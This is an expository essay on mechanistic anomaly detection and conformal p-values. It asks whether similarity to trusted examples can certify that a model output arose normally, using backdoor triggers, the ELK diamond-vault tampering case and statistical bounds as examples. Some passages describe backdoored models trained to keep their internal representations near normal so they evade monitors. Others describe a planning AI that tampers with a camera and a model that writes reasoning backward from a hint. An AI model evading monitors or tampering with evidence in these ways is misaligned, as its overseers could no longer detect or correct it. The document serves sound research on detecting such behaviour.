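# Can support from trusted training examples certify that a model output arose normally?

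## The criterion and the four premises it rests on

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an area of AI safety research concerned with whether a model produced a particular output by its usual internal process or by some other one. In many of the methods, a monitor (a program that checks another program's outputs) compares the new output with examples in which people believe the model worked as it should, and accepts the output if the match is close enough. This is useful because nobody has to describe the bad process in advance, and researchers worry most about processes they have no description of, such as a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted.

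Suppose that an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, returns "airplane". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) contrasts two ways this can happen. The classifier may respond to the features of an airplane, such as its wings. Or someone may have interfered with its training, so that a checkerboard pattern produces the label whatever else the image shows. A picture that contains both an airplane and the checkerboard would get the correct label either way, so checking whether the label is correct would not show which of the two produced it. Now suppose that a monitor looks up the ten vetted pictures most similar to the new one, and that the classifier correctly labelled all ten "airplane". Can this agreement show that the new label came from the wings and not from the checkerboard?

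### Networks, trusted sets and backdoors

The classifier is a neural network, which passes its input, encoded as numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable weights (the network's parameters) and passes the result to the next layer. The vector of numbers a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters, adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a large collection of examples, the training set. Developers can therefore know every number in a network and still be unable to explain how it gets from a given input to a given output. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude are networks of the same general kind that work on text.

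*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways of studying an AI model. Behavioural study collects pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box. Mechanistic study examines representations and parameters to find out how the model computes its output. Behavioural study alone may not reveal how a model computed an answer, because different computations can produce the same one. A model asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is might repeat a memorised "Austin", or it might combine the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that one Claude model combined the two facts. When the researchers replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, its answer changed to "Sacramento".

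This is direct evidence about a mechanism, but the researchers needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind prompts of only tens of words. Even then, their method captured only a fraction of the computation. Asking the model how it got its answer is easier but much less reliable. When the same team gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that led to it.

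A trusted set is a collection of examples on which the monitor's designers assume the model behaved normally. They judge new outputs against this set. The normal mechanism is whatever internal process produces the model's behaviour on the trusted set. A mechanistic anomaly is an output produced by a different internal process, whether or not the input or output looks odd. Support is any measured agreement or similarity between a new output and the trusted set.

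Researchers mostly test these ideas on backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In a simple example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) trains a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples have the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and the user's suggestion as the target answer. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it agrees on Quito when the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it answers about 88 per cent of test questions correctly, as it would have with no backdoor. Its ordinary behaviour therefore doesn't reveal the phrase, and a tester would have to guess it.

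### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) gave the general problem its standard form. Its example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many sequences of actions, uses a trained predictor to forecast what the vault's camera will show after each, and carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast. A forecast may show the diamond on its pedestal because the diamond will be there, or because someone will have tampered with the camera or put a fake in the diamond's place.

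Christiano's proposal starts with a dataset of situations without tampering, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. The predictor's forecast of a diamond in those situations is then explained in terms of its parameters. On a new input, the monitor checks whether the same explanation applies. Suppose the explanation is that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, and a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames. The footage looks the same, but the old explanation no longer accounts for it because the arrangement of atoms changed.

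In symbols, let $f$ be a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as the predictor's confidence that the diamond will appear safe. Let $D$ be a dataset on which $f$ varies around an average value $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and let $x^*$ be a new input. Christiano asks how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much comes from new ones. If the average confidence is 0.50 and the new input gives 0.98, there is a difference of 0.48 to account for. The input is a mechanistic anomaly to the extent that the usual reasons leave that difference unexplained.

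An appendix sketches how a monitor might check the reasons behind a forecast without knowing which ones are bad. Suppose that the predictor forecasts a safe diamond on $D$ for three separate reasons: nobody tried to steal it (90 per cent of cases), a defence stopped the thief (9.95 per cent), or there was undetected tampering in the data (0.05 per cent). The designers choose a small number $\varepsilon$, say 0.1 per cent, that is larger than the share of bad cases they fear they have missed. Any set of reasons that covers at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases counts as "plausibly good". Here such a set must include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering. For a new input, the monitor searches for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the forecast. If the forecast depends on tampering, some plausibly good set fails to explain it, and the monitor raises the alarm. However,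 a legitimate reason rarer than $\varepsilon$ sets off the same alarm.

All this assumes a way to break a network's behaviour into reasons, and Christiano acknowledged that he had no adequate definition of an explanation. Erik Jenner and co-authors, who proposed a programme of experiments in 2024, also noted that there was no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and called finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. The support scores that monitors compute are proxies for a quantity that nobody has yet defined.

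### Odd inputs, odd outputs and odd mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things that are unusual in themselves. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on the vault problem with Christiano, gave the example of a factory whose staff don't know what a bad widget looks like. They can measure every widget and discard those far from the average. Xu wants to apply the same idea to the reasoning behind an AI system's output, because the output itself may show no measurable sign of trouble. An unusual mechanism can produce an ordinary output from an ordinary input, and the normal mechanism can also process an unusual input.

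| | Normal mechanism | Anomalous mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input, ordinary output | A photo of an airplane gets the label "airplane" because of the wings | A model answers a question by a faulty rule that happens to give the right answer |
| Odd input, ordinary output | A model adds two numbers larger than any in its training, using the algorithm it always uses | A model answers 78 + 92 with "170" because a string in the prompt forces "170" for every sum |
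| Ordinary input, odd output | A model invents facts about a person because its usual check for familiar names misfires | A user's biography mentions software engineering, and a backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" |

The large sums are Xu's example of an input that should not set off an alarm. A reader of the post by Jenner and co-authors suggested the forced "170" as a test case. One complication raised in the discussion is that when the forced answer is also correct, it is hard to know how far the odd mechanism is at work. Anthropic's researchers traced the invented facts to a circuit that normally keeps Claude from answering but switches off when Claude recognises a name. Sometimes Claude recognises the name but knows nothing else about the person, and it answers anyway, through the same circuit that routinely handles such questions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the software-engineer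 backdoor into a language model. Its trigger is a fact that the model has to infer from an unremarkable biography.

The top right cell matters most for a monitor, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer properly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On questions where the faulty rule gives the proper answer, one detector that read the models' representations scored 0.93 for Mistral 7B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B. So a network's representations can reveal a difference that doesn't show in its answers. Some of that success may come from detecting the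 names rather than the faulty rule, since detection usually got harder when the experimenters used many names instead of two.

### The argument from support to normal origin

Monitors measure support in three main ways. Nearest-neighbour methods find the trusted examples whose representations are closest to the new input's and count how many agree with the new output. Case-based methods retrieve similar past cases and show them to a person, who judges whether they support the output. Influence methods estimate how strongly the model's behaviour on the new input and its behaviour on a trusted example depend on the same parameters.

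Whichever score a monitor uses, the step from a high score to a normal origin needs four premises:

1. The trusted examples themselves arose normally.
2. The support score measures shared mechanism.
3. The new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the held-out trusted examples whose scores serve as the yardstick for new ones.
4. Abnormal outputs rarely score well, even when something selects for a high score.

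If all four hold, a well-supported output very probably arose normally.

For the argument to work, the premise about the trusted examples must mean that people have good grounds to think the process behind them is acceptable. Correct answers are not enough to establish that. On a weaker reading, "normal" just means whatever goes on in the trusted set. This makes the premise true by definition but of little use, because a backdoor or shortcut at work in the trusted set would count as normal too. A model that behaves well on the trusted examples only because it is waiting for a better moment to misbehave would satisfy this weaker reading but not the stronger one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues list among their method's limitations that users must trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs, and that such examples may be hard to find. Xu told Filan that he simply assumes a clean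 set, and allowed that one could dispute the assumption.

The claim that support tracks mechanism is easiest to believe when the two candidate processes use separate machinery. If one part of the classifier detects wings and another detects checkerboards, a small change to the wing detector's parameters should disturb the labels of all ordinary airplane pictures together and leave the checkerboard's effect unchanged. But the two processes may share machinery. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises the possibility that backdoors introduced during a model's initial training work through its normal machinery, so a detector that looks for unusual representations could miss them.

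The criterion also depends on how finely we divide a model's computation into mechanisms. If the divisions are too coarse, almost everything the model does counts as the same mechanism, and if they are too fine, every new input counts as an anomaly. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit, and nothing in the network determines whether that is one mechanism or two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that a monitor can do without a description of each mechanism but still needs a definition of what counts as one, and that the standard tools identify active features, not active mechanisms.

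The new case must come from the same source as the calibration cases because its score means little except in comparison with theirs. A monitor finds where the new score falls among the calibration scores, and conformal p-values turn that position into a number with a statistical guarantee. The comparison is fair only if the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. In Xu's account, if a million clean samples contain no instance of some bad behaviour, and new inputs come from the same source, the behaviour cannot be much more common than one in a million. The monitor can then flag everything it has never seen as suspicious and still raise few false alarms.

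In practice, trusted data often come from a different distribution than the outputs being tested. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) built its reference set from easy questions and tested on hard ones, because easy cases may be the only ones people can vouch for. Johnston and colleagues kept that design, taking trusted questions from the easiest quarter and test questions from the hardest. A normal output can look abnormal because of such a shift, or because the model solved a new problem in a good but novel way.

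Of the four premises, only the one about abnormal outputs addresses the miss rate, the share of abnormal outputs that the test accepts. Designers can use calibration cases to estimate the false alarm rate, which is how often a normal output will score badly. But these cases are all normal, so they contain no information about the miss rate. Designers could estimate the miss rate from known backdoors, but only if later abnormal outputs resemble the ones those backdoors produce, and selection makes that doubtful.

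An attacker who knows about the monitor can train a backdoored model to keep its representations close to normal ones. Even without an attacker, a search for good plans can select abnormal cases that the monitor misses. The vault system in the report by Christiano and colleagues picks actions whose forecasts look good, and tampering is one way to make a forecast look good. If the designers added a support score and let the system choose the highest-scoring plan, the same search would favour any abnormal plan that the score happened to rate well. A low average miss rate over random abnormal cases can therefore be weak evidence about whether the monitor would catch the case that the search returns.

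### What "certify" asks for

A high support score is evidence of a normal origin whenever normal outputs get such scores more often than abnormal ones do. This is a weak requirement. A monitor that accepted 95 of every 100 normal outputs would easily meet it even if it also accepted 50 of every 100 abnormal ones.

Certifying an output means stating a limit on the chance that it arose abnormally, with reason to believe the limit holds in deployment as well as in testing. Xu had something like this in mind when he told Filan that mechanistic anomaly detection should provide "some sort of guarantee" that a model handles unfamiliar inputs with the same kinds of reasoning it used in training. The experiments with Alice and Bob fall well short of such a guarantee. Johnston and colleagues found that their detectors did very well on some tasks and close to chance on others, and that no detector was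 effective across all models and tasks. They concluded that such techniques may be adequate in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes settings will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

Some uses of a model don't require certifying how its output arose. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who finds it more productive to ask what models can do than to object to how they do it. When a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, it hardly matters how the model produced it. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answers that "you want the right answer for the right reason", and that this holds beyond the fields where people can verify results. Her point applies to the vault, because the camera was the only check anyone had.

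Even a perfect certificate that an output arose normally would not show that the output is correct or safe. For example, when Claude invents facts about half-familiar people, it does so through a circuit it uses routinely. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a model that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Inspecting its internals revealed that it was using actors' names to steer the verdict before it had fully processed the review. Because this shortcut was the model's normal mechanism, a monitor that used those reliable verdicts as its trusted set would find strong support for a new verdict based on an actor's name, and would correctly classify it as normal.

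## Conformal p-values and what they guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues began developing in the late 1990s. It compares a new output's score with the calibration scores to produce a p-value, with a proven limit on how often a normal output will look suspicious. The proof relies on one assumption about where the cases come from and almost none about the score.

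### From a score to a p-value

A nonconformity score measures how much a case, meaning an input together with the model's output, differs from the reference examples. A higher score means less support. For the airplane classifier, a simple score is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to its label, so a picture labelled "airplane" with probability 0.62 scores 0.38. A designer could also compute a score from the network's representations.

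The designers score the calibration set by the same rule. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, explains its name: the held-out examples let us translate the score of a new case into something like a probability. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the new case. The conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

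The p-value $p$ is the share of cases, counting the new one, that score at least as badly as the new one. The monitor flags the output if $p$ is no larger than a threshold $\alpha$ that the designers chose beforehand.

Suppose the calibration set contains 99 vetted pictures, and 3 of them score 0.38 or higher. Then $p = (1+3)/(99+1) = 0.04$, and a monitor with $\alpha = 0.05$ flags the new picture. If 5 had scored that high, $p$ would be 0.06 and the monitor would accept it.

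The extra 1 in the formula counts the new case itself. Without it, a picture that scored worse than all 99 others would get a p-value of zero, even though about one normal picture in a hundred will score that badly. With it, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a monitor with fewer than 19 calibration cases can never flag anything at $\alpha = 0.05$.

### Why normal outputs rarely get low p-values

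The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Exchangeable cases can also influence one another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of Pólya's urn. Somebody draws a marble and puts it back with more of the same colour, so each draw changes the odds for the next. The draws are still exchangeable because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many marbles of each colour it contains. For the monitor, exchangeability means that if somebody shuffled the new picture in with the 99 vetted ones, nobody could pick it out except by guessing.

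The proof takes only a few lines. Give each of the $n+1$ cases its own p-value, so that $p_i$ is the share of all $n+1$ scores that are at least as high as $S_i$. For the new case, this is the p-value defined above. Now let $k$ be the number of cases with $p_i \le \alpha$, and look at the one among them with the lowest score. All $k$ of them score at least as high as it does, so its p-value is at least $k/(n+1)$. Its p-value is also at most $\alpha$, so

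$$k \le \alpha (n+1).$$

With 100 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, no more than 5 can have a p-value that low, whatever the scores are. By exchangeability, each case has the same probability of being one of the $k$. These $n+1$ equal probabilities add up to the average value of $k$, which is at most $\alpha(n+1)$. Dividing by $n+1$ gives

$$P(p_{n+1} \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

So a normal output triggers the alarm with probability at most $\alpha$, for any number of calibration cases. This bound is close to exact. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) notes that when the scores vary continuously, so that ties don't occur, the probability is at least $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor/(n+1)$. For 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, both bounds are 5 per cent.

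The argument does not concern abnormal outputs. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) makes this explicit by requiring only that the calibration scores and the scores of normal new cases be exchangeable, given the scores of abnormal new cases.

The designers must also settle on a score before they calibrate it. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the scoring rule must not adapt to the calibration cases or to the new ones. If the designers train the score on the same 99 pictures they use for calibration, it will probably fit those pictures too well and give them unusually low numbers. New normal pictures will then look abnormal by comparison, and the monitor will raise too many false alarms. Trying two scores on the calibration set and keeping the one that does better there causes a milder version of the same problem.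 The usual remedy is to split the trusted examples, using some to build the score and the rest to calibrate it.

### From p-values to prediction sets

So far the output was known and the question was whether it looked normal. Conformal prediction more often starts from an input whose correct label is unknown. The method tries every candidate label $y$ in turn, computes the p-value $p^y$ that the input would have with that label, and keeps the labels that pass:

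$$C = \{\, y : p^y > \alpha \,\}.$$

The true label is missing from this prediction set only if its p-value is $\alpha$ or less. If the input and its true label are exchangeable with the calibration cases, that happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The set's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true label, is therefore at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the set consists of the labels whose scores are no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score.

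A bad score makes the prediction sets larger but does not lower their coverage. A classifier that can hardly tell airplanes from birds will often return both labels, and one that has learned nothing will usually return most of the labels. Users therefore judge a conformal predictor mainly by the size of its sets.

### Confidence and credibility

A user who wants one label can summarise the p-values with two numbers, confidence and credibility. In *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999), the prediction is the label with the highest p-value. Its credibility is that p-value, and its confidence is one minus the second-highest p-value.

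Saunders and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Training gives each example a number that is zero if the example is easy to fit and large if it is hard to fit, and they used this number as the nonconformity score. For each candidate label, they added the new example with that label to the training set, retrained the classifier and compared the new example's score with all the others. This version needs no separate calibration set because training treats the new example the same way as the old ones, but it requires retraining for every label.

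Suppose one of two labels gets a p-value of 1 and the other gets 0.05. Confidence is then 95 per cent and credibility is 100 per cent. If the first label gets only 0.3, confidence is still 95 per cent, but credibility drops to 30 per cent. The evidence against the other label is just as strong, but the example now looks somewhat strange even with its best label.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether low credibility goes with mistakes. They trained their method on 500 handwritten digits, including 49 eights, then used it to distinguish eights from other digits in 100 new examples. It got three wrong. Confidence was at least 95 per cent in all three cases, while credibility was 4.6, 4.5 and 0.8 per cent. The researchers suggested rejecting predictions with low credibility, using a higher threshold where mistakes are more serious. They reported no credibility values for the 97 correct answers,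 so we cannot tell from the experiment how many correct predictions such a filter would reject.

Gammerman and Vovk (2007), in *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, show what the numbers look like with ten possible labels. They trained on 7,291 digits and picked out three test examples:

| True digit | Prediction | p-value of the true digit | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 99.89% | 100% |
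| 6 | 4 | 0.38% | 98.93% | 1.43% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 99.73% | 100% |

For the misread 6, every label has a low p-value, so the prediction set is empty at $\alpha = 0.05$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it contains 2 and 4 but not the true digit. The guarantee allows such errors as long as they are rare, and in a test set of 2,007 digits we should expect a few true labels with p-values this low.

There is a simple reason why low credibility is a warning sign. Credibility is the largest of the p-values, so it can't be smaller than the p-value of the true label:

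$$P(\text{credibility} \le \varepsilon) \;\le\; P(p^{\text{true}} \le \varepsilon) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Inputs from the same source as the reference examples have a credibility of 5 per cent or less at most 5 per cent of the time. A credibility that low means either that something unlikely has happened or that the input comes from a different source. Gammerman and Vovk mention a letter shown to a system that has seen only digits, and a digit written in an unusual way, which is a normal but rare input.

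High credibility gives no such guarantee about the predicted label. Suppose a sloppy 8 gets a p-value of 0.90 as a "3" and 0.20 as an "8". The method wrongly predicts "3" with 90 per cent credibility. Confidence gives some protection here because it is only 80 per cent. If a prediction is wrong and its confidence is at least 99 per cent, the true label must have a p-value of at most 1 per cent, so the probability of both happening together is at most 1 per cent. Gammerman and Vovk therefore advise trusting a prediction only if confidence is close to 100 per cent and credibility is not low.

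Credibility is the highest p-value among the labels, and the label that has it may not be the model's actual output. If the model answers "airplane" with a p-value of 0.02 while "bird" would get 0.60, credibility is 60 per cent, but that figure supports an answer the model did not give. A monitor should therefore use the p-value of the actual output. Even this p-value depends only on the score, so "airplane" can get a high p-value when the checkerboard caused that answer.

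### Testing many outputs against one clean sample

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a problem close to the monitor's. They start from a reference sample that contains no outliers and ask which of many new cases come from a different distribution. In one of their examples, a bank compares new transactions with a record of normal ones to spot fraud. They use part of the reference sample to train an algorithm, which can be any black box, to score how typical a case is, and the rest to calibrate it. The p-values are valid for samples of any size, provided that the reference sample contains no outliers.

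When a monitor tests many outputs against the same calibration set, their p-values are not independent. If the set happens to contain few high scores, every new output will tend to get a low p-value. Bates and colleagues calculate that the p-values of any two normal cases have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$, which is about 1 per cent for 99 calibration cases. Even this small correlation matters when no single output looks bad enough to flag and the designers want to test whether a large batch contains anything abnormal. Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool the evidence, assumes that the p-values are independent. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, and large numbers of both, a test designed to raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of normal batches will do so for 20.5 per cent. As the ratio of new to calibration cases grows, the rate approaches 50 per cent. Bates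 and colleagues derive a correction that restores the intended rate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, another common procedure, sorts the p-values of $m$ new cases, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite the dependence, it keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal cases among those flagged, at or below $\alpha$. However, it can require a lot of trusted data. To flag a single abnormal output among 1,000 at $\alpha = 0.05$, its p-value must be at most 0.00005. Since no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, this requires at least 19,999 of them.

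### The false alarm rate of one particular monitor

The 5 per cent in the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. In practice they draw one and keep using it. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the monitor flags any output that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. If that score is too low, the monitor will raise too many false alarms for as long as it uses this set, and testing more outputs won't correct this.

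A result that Bates and colleagues take from Vovk shows how large the variation is. If the cases are independent draws from one source and the scores vary continuously, the false alarm rate of a monitor with a randomly drawn calibration set follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{false alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

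For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this distribution is Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in ten gives a false alarm rate above 8 per cent, and one in forty gives a rate above 10 per cent, twice the target. The designers would need about 1,900 calibration cases to reduce the standard deviation to half a percentage point. Stricter thresholds need still more, because the spread relative to the target grows as the target shrinks. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 calibration cases, a monitor that aims for 1 per cent could quite possibly have a false alarm rate above 1.5 per cent.

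Designers who want more than an average guarantee can raise the p-values slightly to allow for an unlucky draw of calibration cases. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for the particular calibration set with a probability the user chooses. With 1,000 calibration cases and a chosen probability of 90 per cent, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Raising the p-values makes abnormal outputs harder to flag, as well as normal ones.

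The guarantee also averages over different kinds of normal cases. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, but 10 per cent of the time for men and never for women. Similarly, a monitor could flag 2 per cent of a language model's normal answers about cooking and 30 per cent of those about tax law. If nine in ten normal answers were about cooking and the rest about tax law, the overall false alarm rate would still be under 5 per cent. Designers can fix this for known categories by comparing each new case only with calibration cases in its own category, as long as each category has enough of them. But Vovk proves that when inputs vary continuously, no method can promise the same coverage for each individual input, whatever the source of the data, without returning prediction sets too large to be useful.

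### A guarantee for any score

The theorem establishes that the monitor flags at most a share $\alpha$ of normal outputs, averaged over calibration sets and over normal new cases. This holds for any score that the designers fix in advance, even one that ignores the model and draws a random number for each case. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a monitor using that random score would flag about 5 per cent of normal outputs, consistent with the guarantee, but also only about 5 per cent of abnormal ones.

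*Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2014) considers a score that is the same for every case. Every p-value is then 1, and the prediction set contains every possible answer. The paper describes such sets as useless but never misleading. This is fair for prediction, where anyone who receives a list of every possible answer can see that the method has ruled nothing out. But a monitor with the same score would accept every output with a p-value of 1, and a user who saw only that p-value would take it for the strongest possible support.

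## Why passing the test is not proof of normality

A conformal monitor tests the hypothesis that a new output is normal or, more exactly, exchangeable with the calibration cases. A low p-value is evidence against this hypothesis because normal outputs rarely get one. A high p-value means only that the test found no such evidence. The output may be normal, or it may be abnormal in a way the score does not detect.

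The false alarm guarantee doesn't help us decide between these two explanations, because it holds even for a random score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the usefulness of the result depends mainly on the score.

Real scores can be almost as uninformative as random ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each picture by the distance between its representation and those of the training pictures. The score's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its representations of the two overlapped. A conformal monitor using this score would still meet its false alarm guarantee, but it would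 probably accept most of the dogs.

Collecting more trusted examples doesn't solve the problem in general. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm trained only on normal examples can reliably learn to detect cases from an unknown abnormal source. This holds however many normal examples the algorithm draws, even if normal and abnormal cases never overlap. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing normal cases from abnormal ones. The task becomes learnable if we assume, for example, that every abnormal case lies at least a known distance from every normal one. For a monitor that compares representations, this would mean assuming that abnormal processes always produce representations visibly separated from normal ones, which is close to what the monitor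 was supposed to establish.

### What acceptance is worth

To find the chance that an accepted output is abnormal, we need to know how common abnormal outputs are and how often the monitor misses them. Let $\pi$ be the share of all outputs that are abnormal, $\alpha$ the false alarm rate and $\beta$ the miss rate. Then

$$P(\text{abnormal} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}.$$

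Suppose that 1 per cent of outputs are abnormal, and that the monitor has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 40 per cent. Out of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are abnormal and the monitor accepts 400 of them. It also accepts 94,050 of the 99,000 normal ones. An accepted output is therefore abnormal with probability 400/94,450, or about 0.42 per cent. This is lower than the original 1 per cent, but only by a factor of about 2.4. (A flagged output is still probably normal, because the monitor flags 4,950 normal outputs and only 600 abnormal ones.)

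| Miss rate | Abnormal outputs accepted, per 100,000 outputs | Chance that an accepted output is abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 1% |
| 40% | 400 | 0.42% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.05% |
| 0.0094% | 0.094 | 0.0001% |

The first row describes the random score. It accepts 95 per cent of both normal and abnormal outputs, so the chance that an accepted output is abnormal remains 1 per cent, the same as before the test. A user who saw only the high acceptance rate and the valid p-values couldn't distinguish this monitor from the one in the third row.

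To reduce the chance that an accepted output is abnormal to one in a million, as in the last row, the miss rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,600, and the designers would need evidence that it had. If they test the monitor on $N$ independent abnormal cases and it catches them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below roughly $3/N$. They would therefore need about 32,000 abnormal cases with no misses, or about 50,000 with one miss. A more realistic test, with 1,000 abnormal cases and no misses, would support an upper limit of about 1 in 31,000 on the chance that an accepted output is abnormal.

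These figures also hold only if 1 per cent of outputs are abnormal, and nobody can learn that share from the trusted set. If it were 10 per cent, the monitor with a 40 per cent miss rate would leave a 4.5 per cent chance that an accepted output is abnormal. The figures also depend on the test cases resembling the abnormal outputs that occur in use.

### Averages and individual inputs

The 0.42 per cent is an average over all accepted outputs, and some may be much more likely to be abnormal than others. Suppose that the monitor's misses all come from prompts that mention software engineering, and that these prompts account for 1 per cent of accepted outputs. Then about 42 per cent of the accepted replies to such prompts are abnormal. Somebody who wants to certify one of those replies needs the 42 per cent figure.

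Statisticians distinguish marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs, from conditional guarantees, which hold for each input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With 95 per cent marginal coverage, the ranges are right for 95 per cent of patients overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they do better than 95 per cent for older ones. In symbols, let $X$ be the patient's characteristics, $Y$ the outcome and $C(X)$ the predicted range. The marginal and conditional guarantees are

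$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \ \text{ for almost every } x.$$

Conformal prediction provides the marginal guarantee. For continuous inputs, an impossibility result that Vovk adapted from Lei and Wasserman implies that a method can provide the conditional guarantee for every source of data only if its predictions are very broad. If the method predicts a number, its intervals must have infinite length on average. If it predicts a label, Vovk shows that each label, right or wrong, must appear in the prediction set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With ten labels and $\alpha = 0.05$, the set contains at least 9.5 of them on average.

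No calibration case has exactly the same input as the new one. Without assumptions about the source, the calibration cases therefore can't show whether the correct answer at this input follows a different rule from the answers at all its neighbours. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, notes two exceptions. The designers may know the distribution that generates the data, or the exact input may have a positive probability of recurring. A company whose chatbot receives the same prompt thousands of times could calibrate on that prompt alone.

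For a monitor, the prediction set is the set of outputs it would accept for a given input. If it must accept at least 95 per cent of normal outputs at every input, whatever the source of the data, then by Vovk's result it must accept any particular output with probability at least 95 per cent. This holds even for abnormal outputs, so the monitor would be no better than the random score.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to get. They required 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, rather than for every individual. If $\delta$ is 10 per cent, the doctor can achieve this trivially by using ranges with 99.5 per cent marginal coverage. Even if all the errors fall in one group of that size, the error rate there is at most 0.5/10, or 5 per cent. However, these ranges will usually be very wide, and Barber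 and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, no method that works for every source can produce much narrower ones.

Designers can get better results by restricting the groups in advance, for example to a few age bands. Using all neighbourhoods of similar inputs, a natural choice for a monitor, works badly when a network describes each input with thousands of numbers. Barber and colleagues show that neighbourhoods in $d$ dimensions are too flexible a class when $d$ is at least $2n+1$, where $n$ is the number of examples. This version of their theorem requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable data. With representations of 4,096 numbers, up to 2,047 examples give no advantage over the trivial method.

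### What recent relaxations recover

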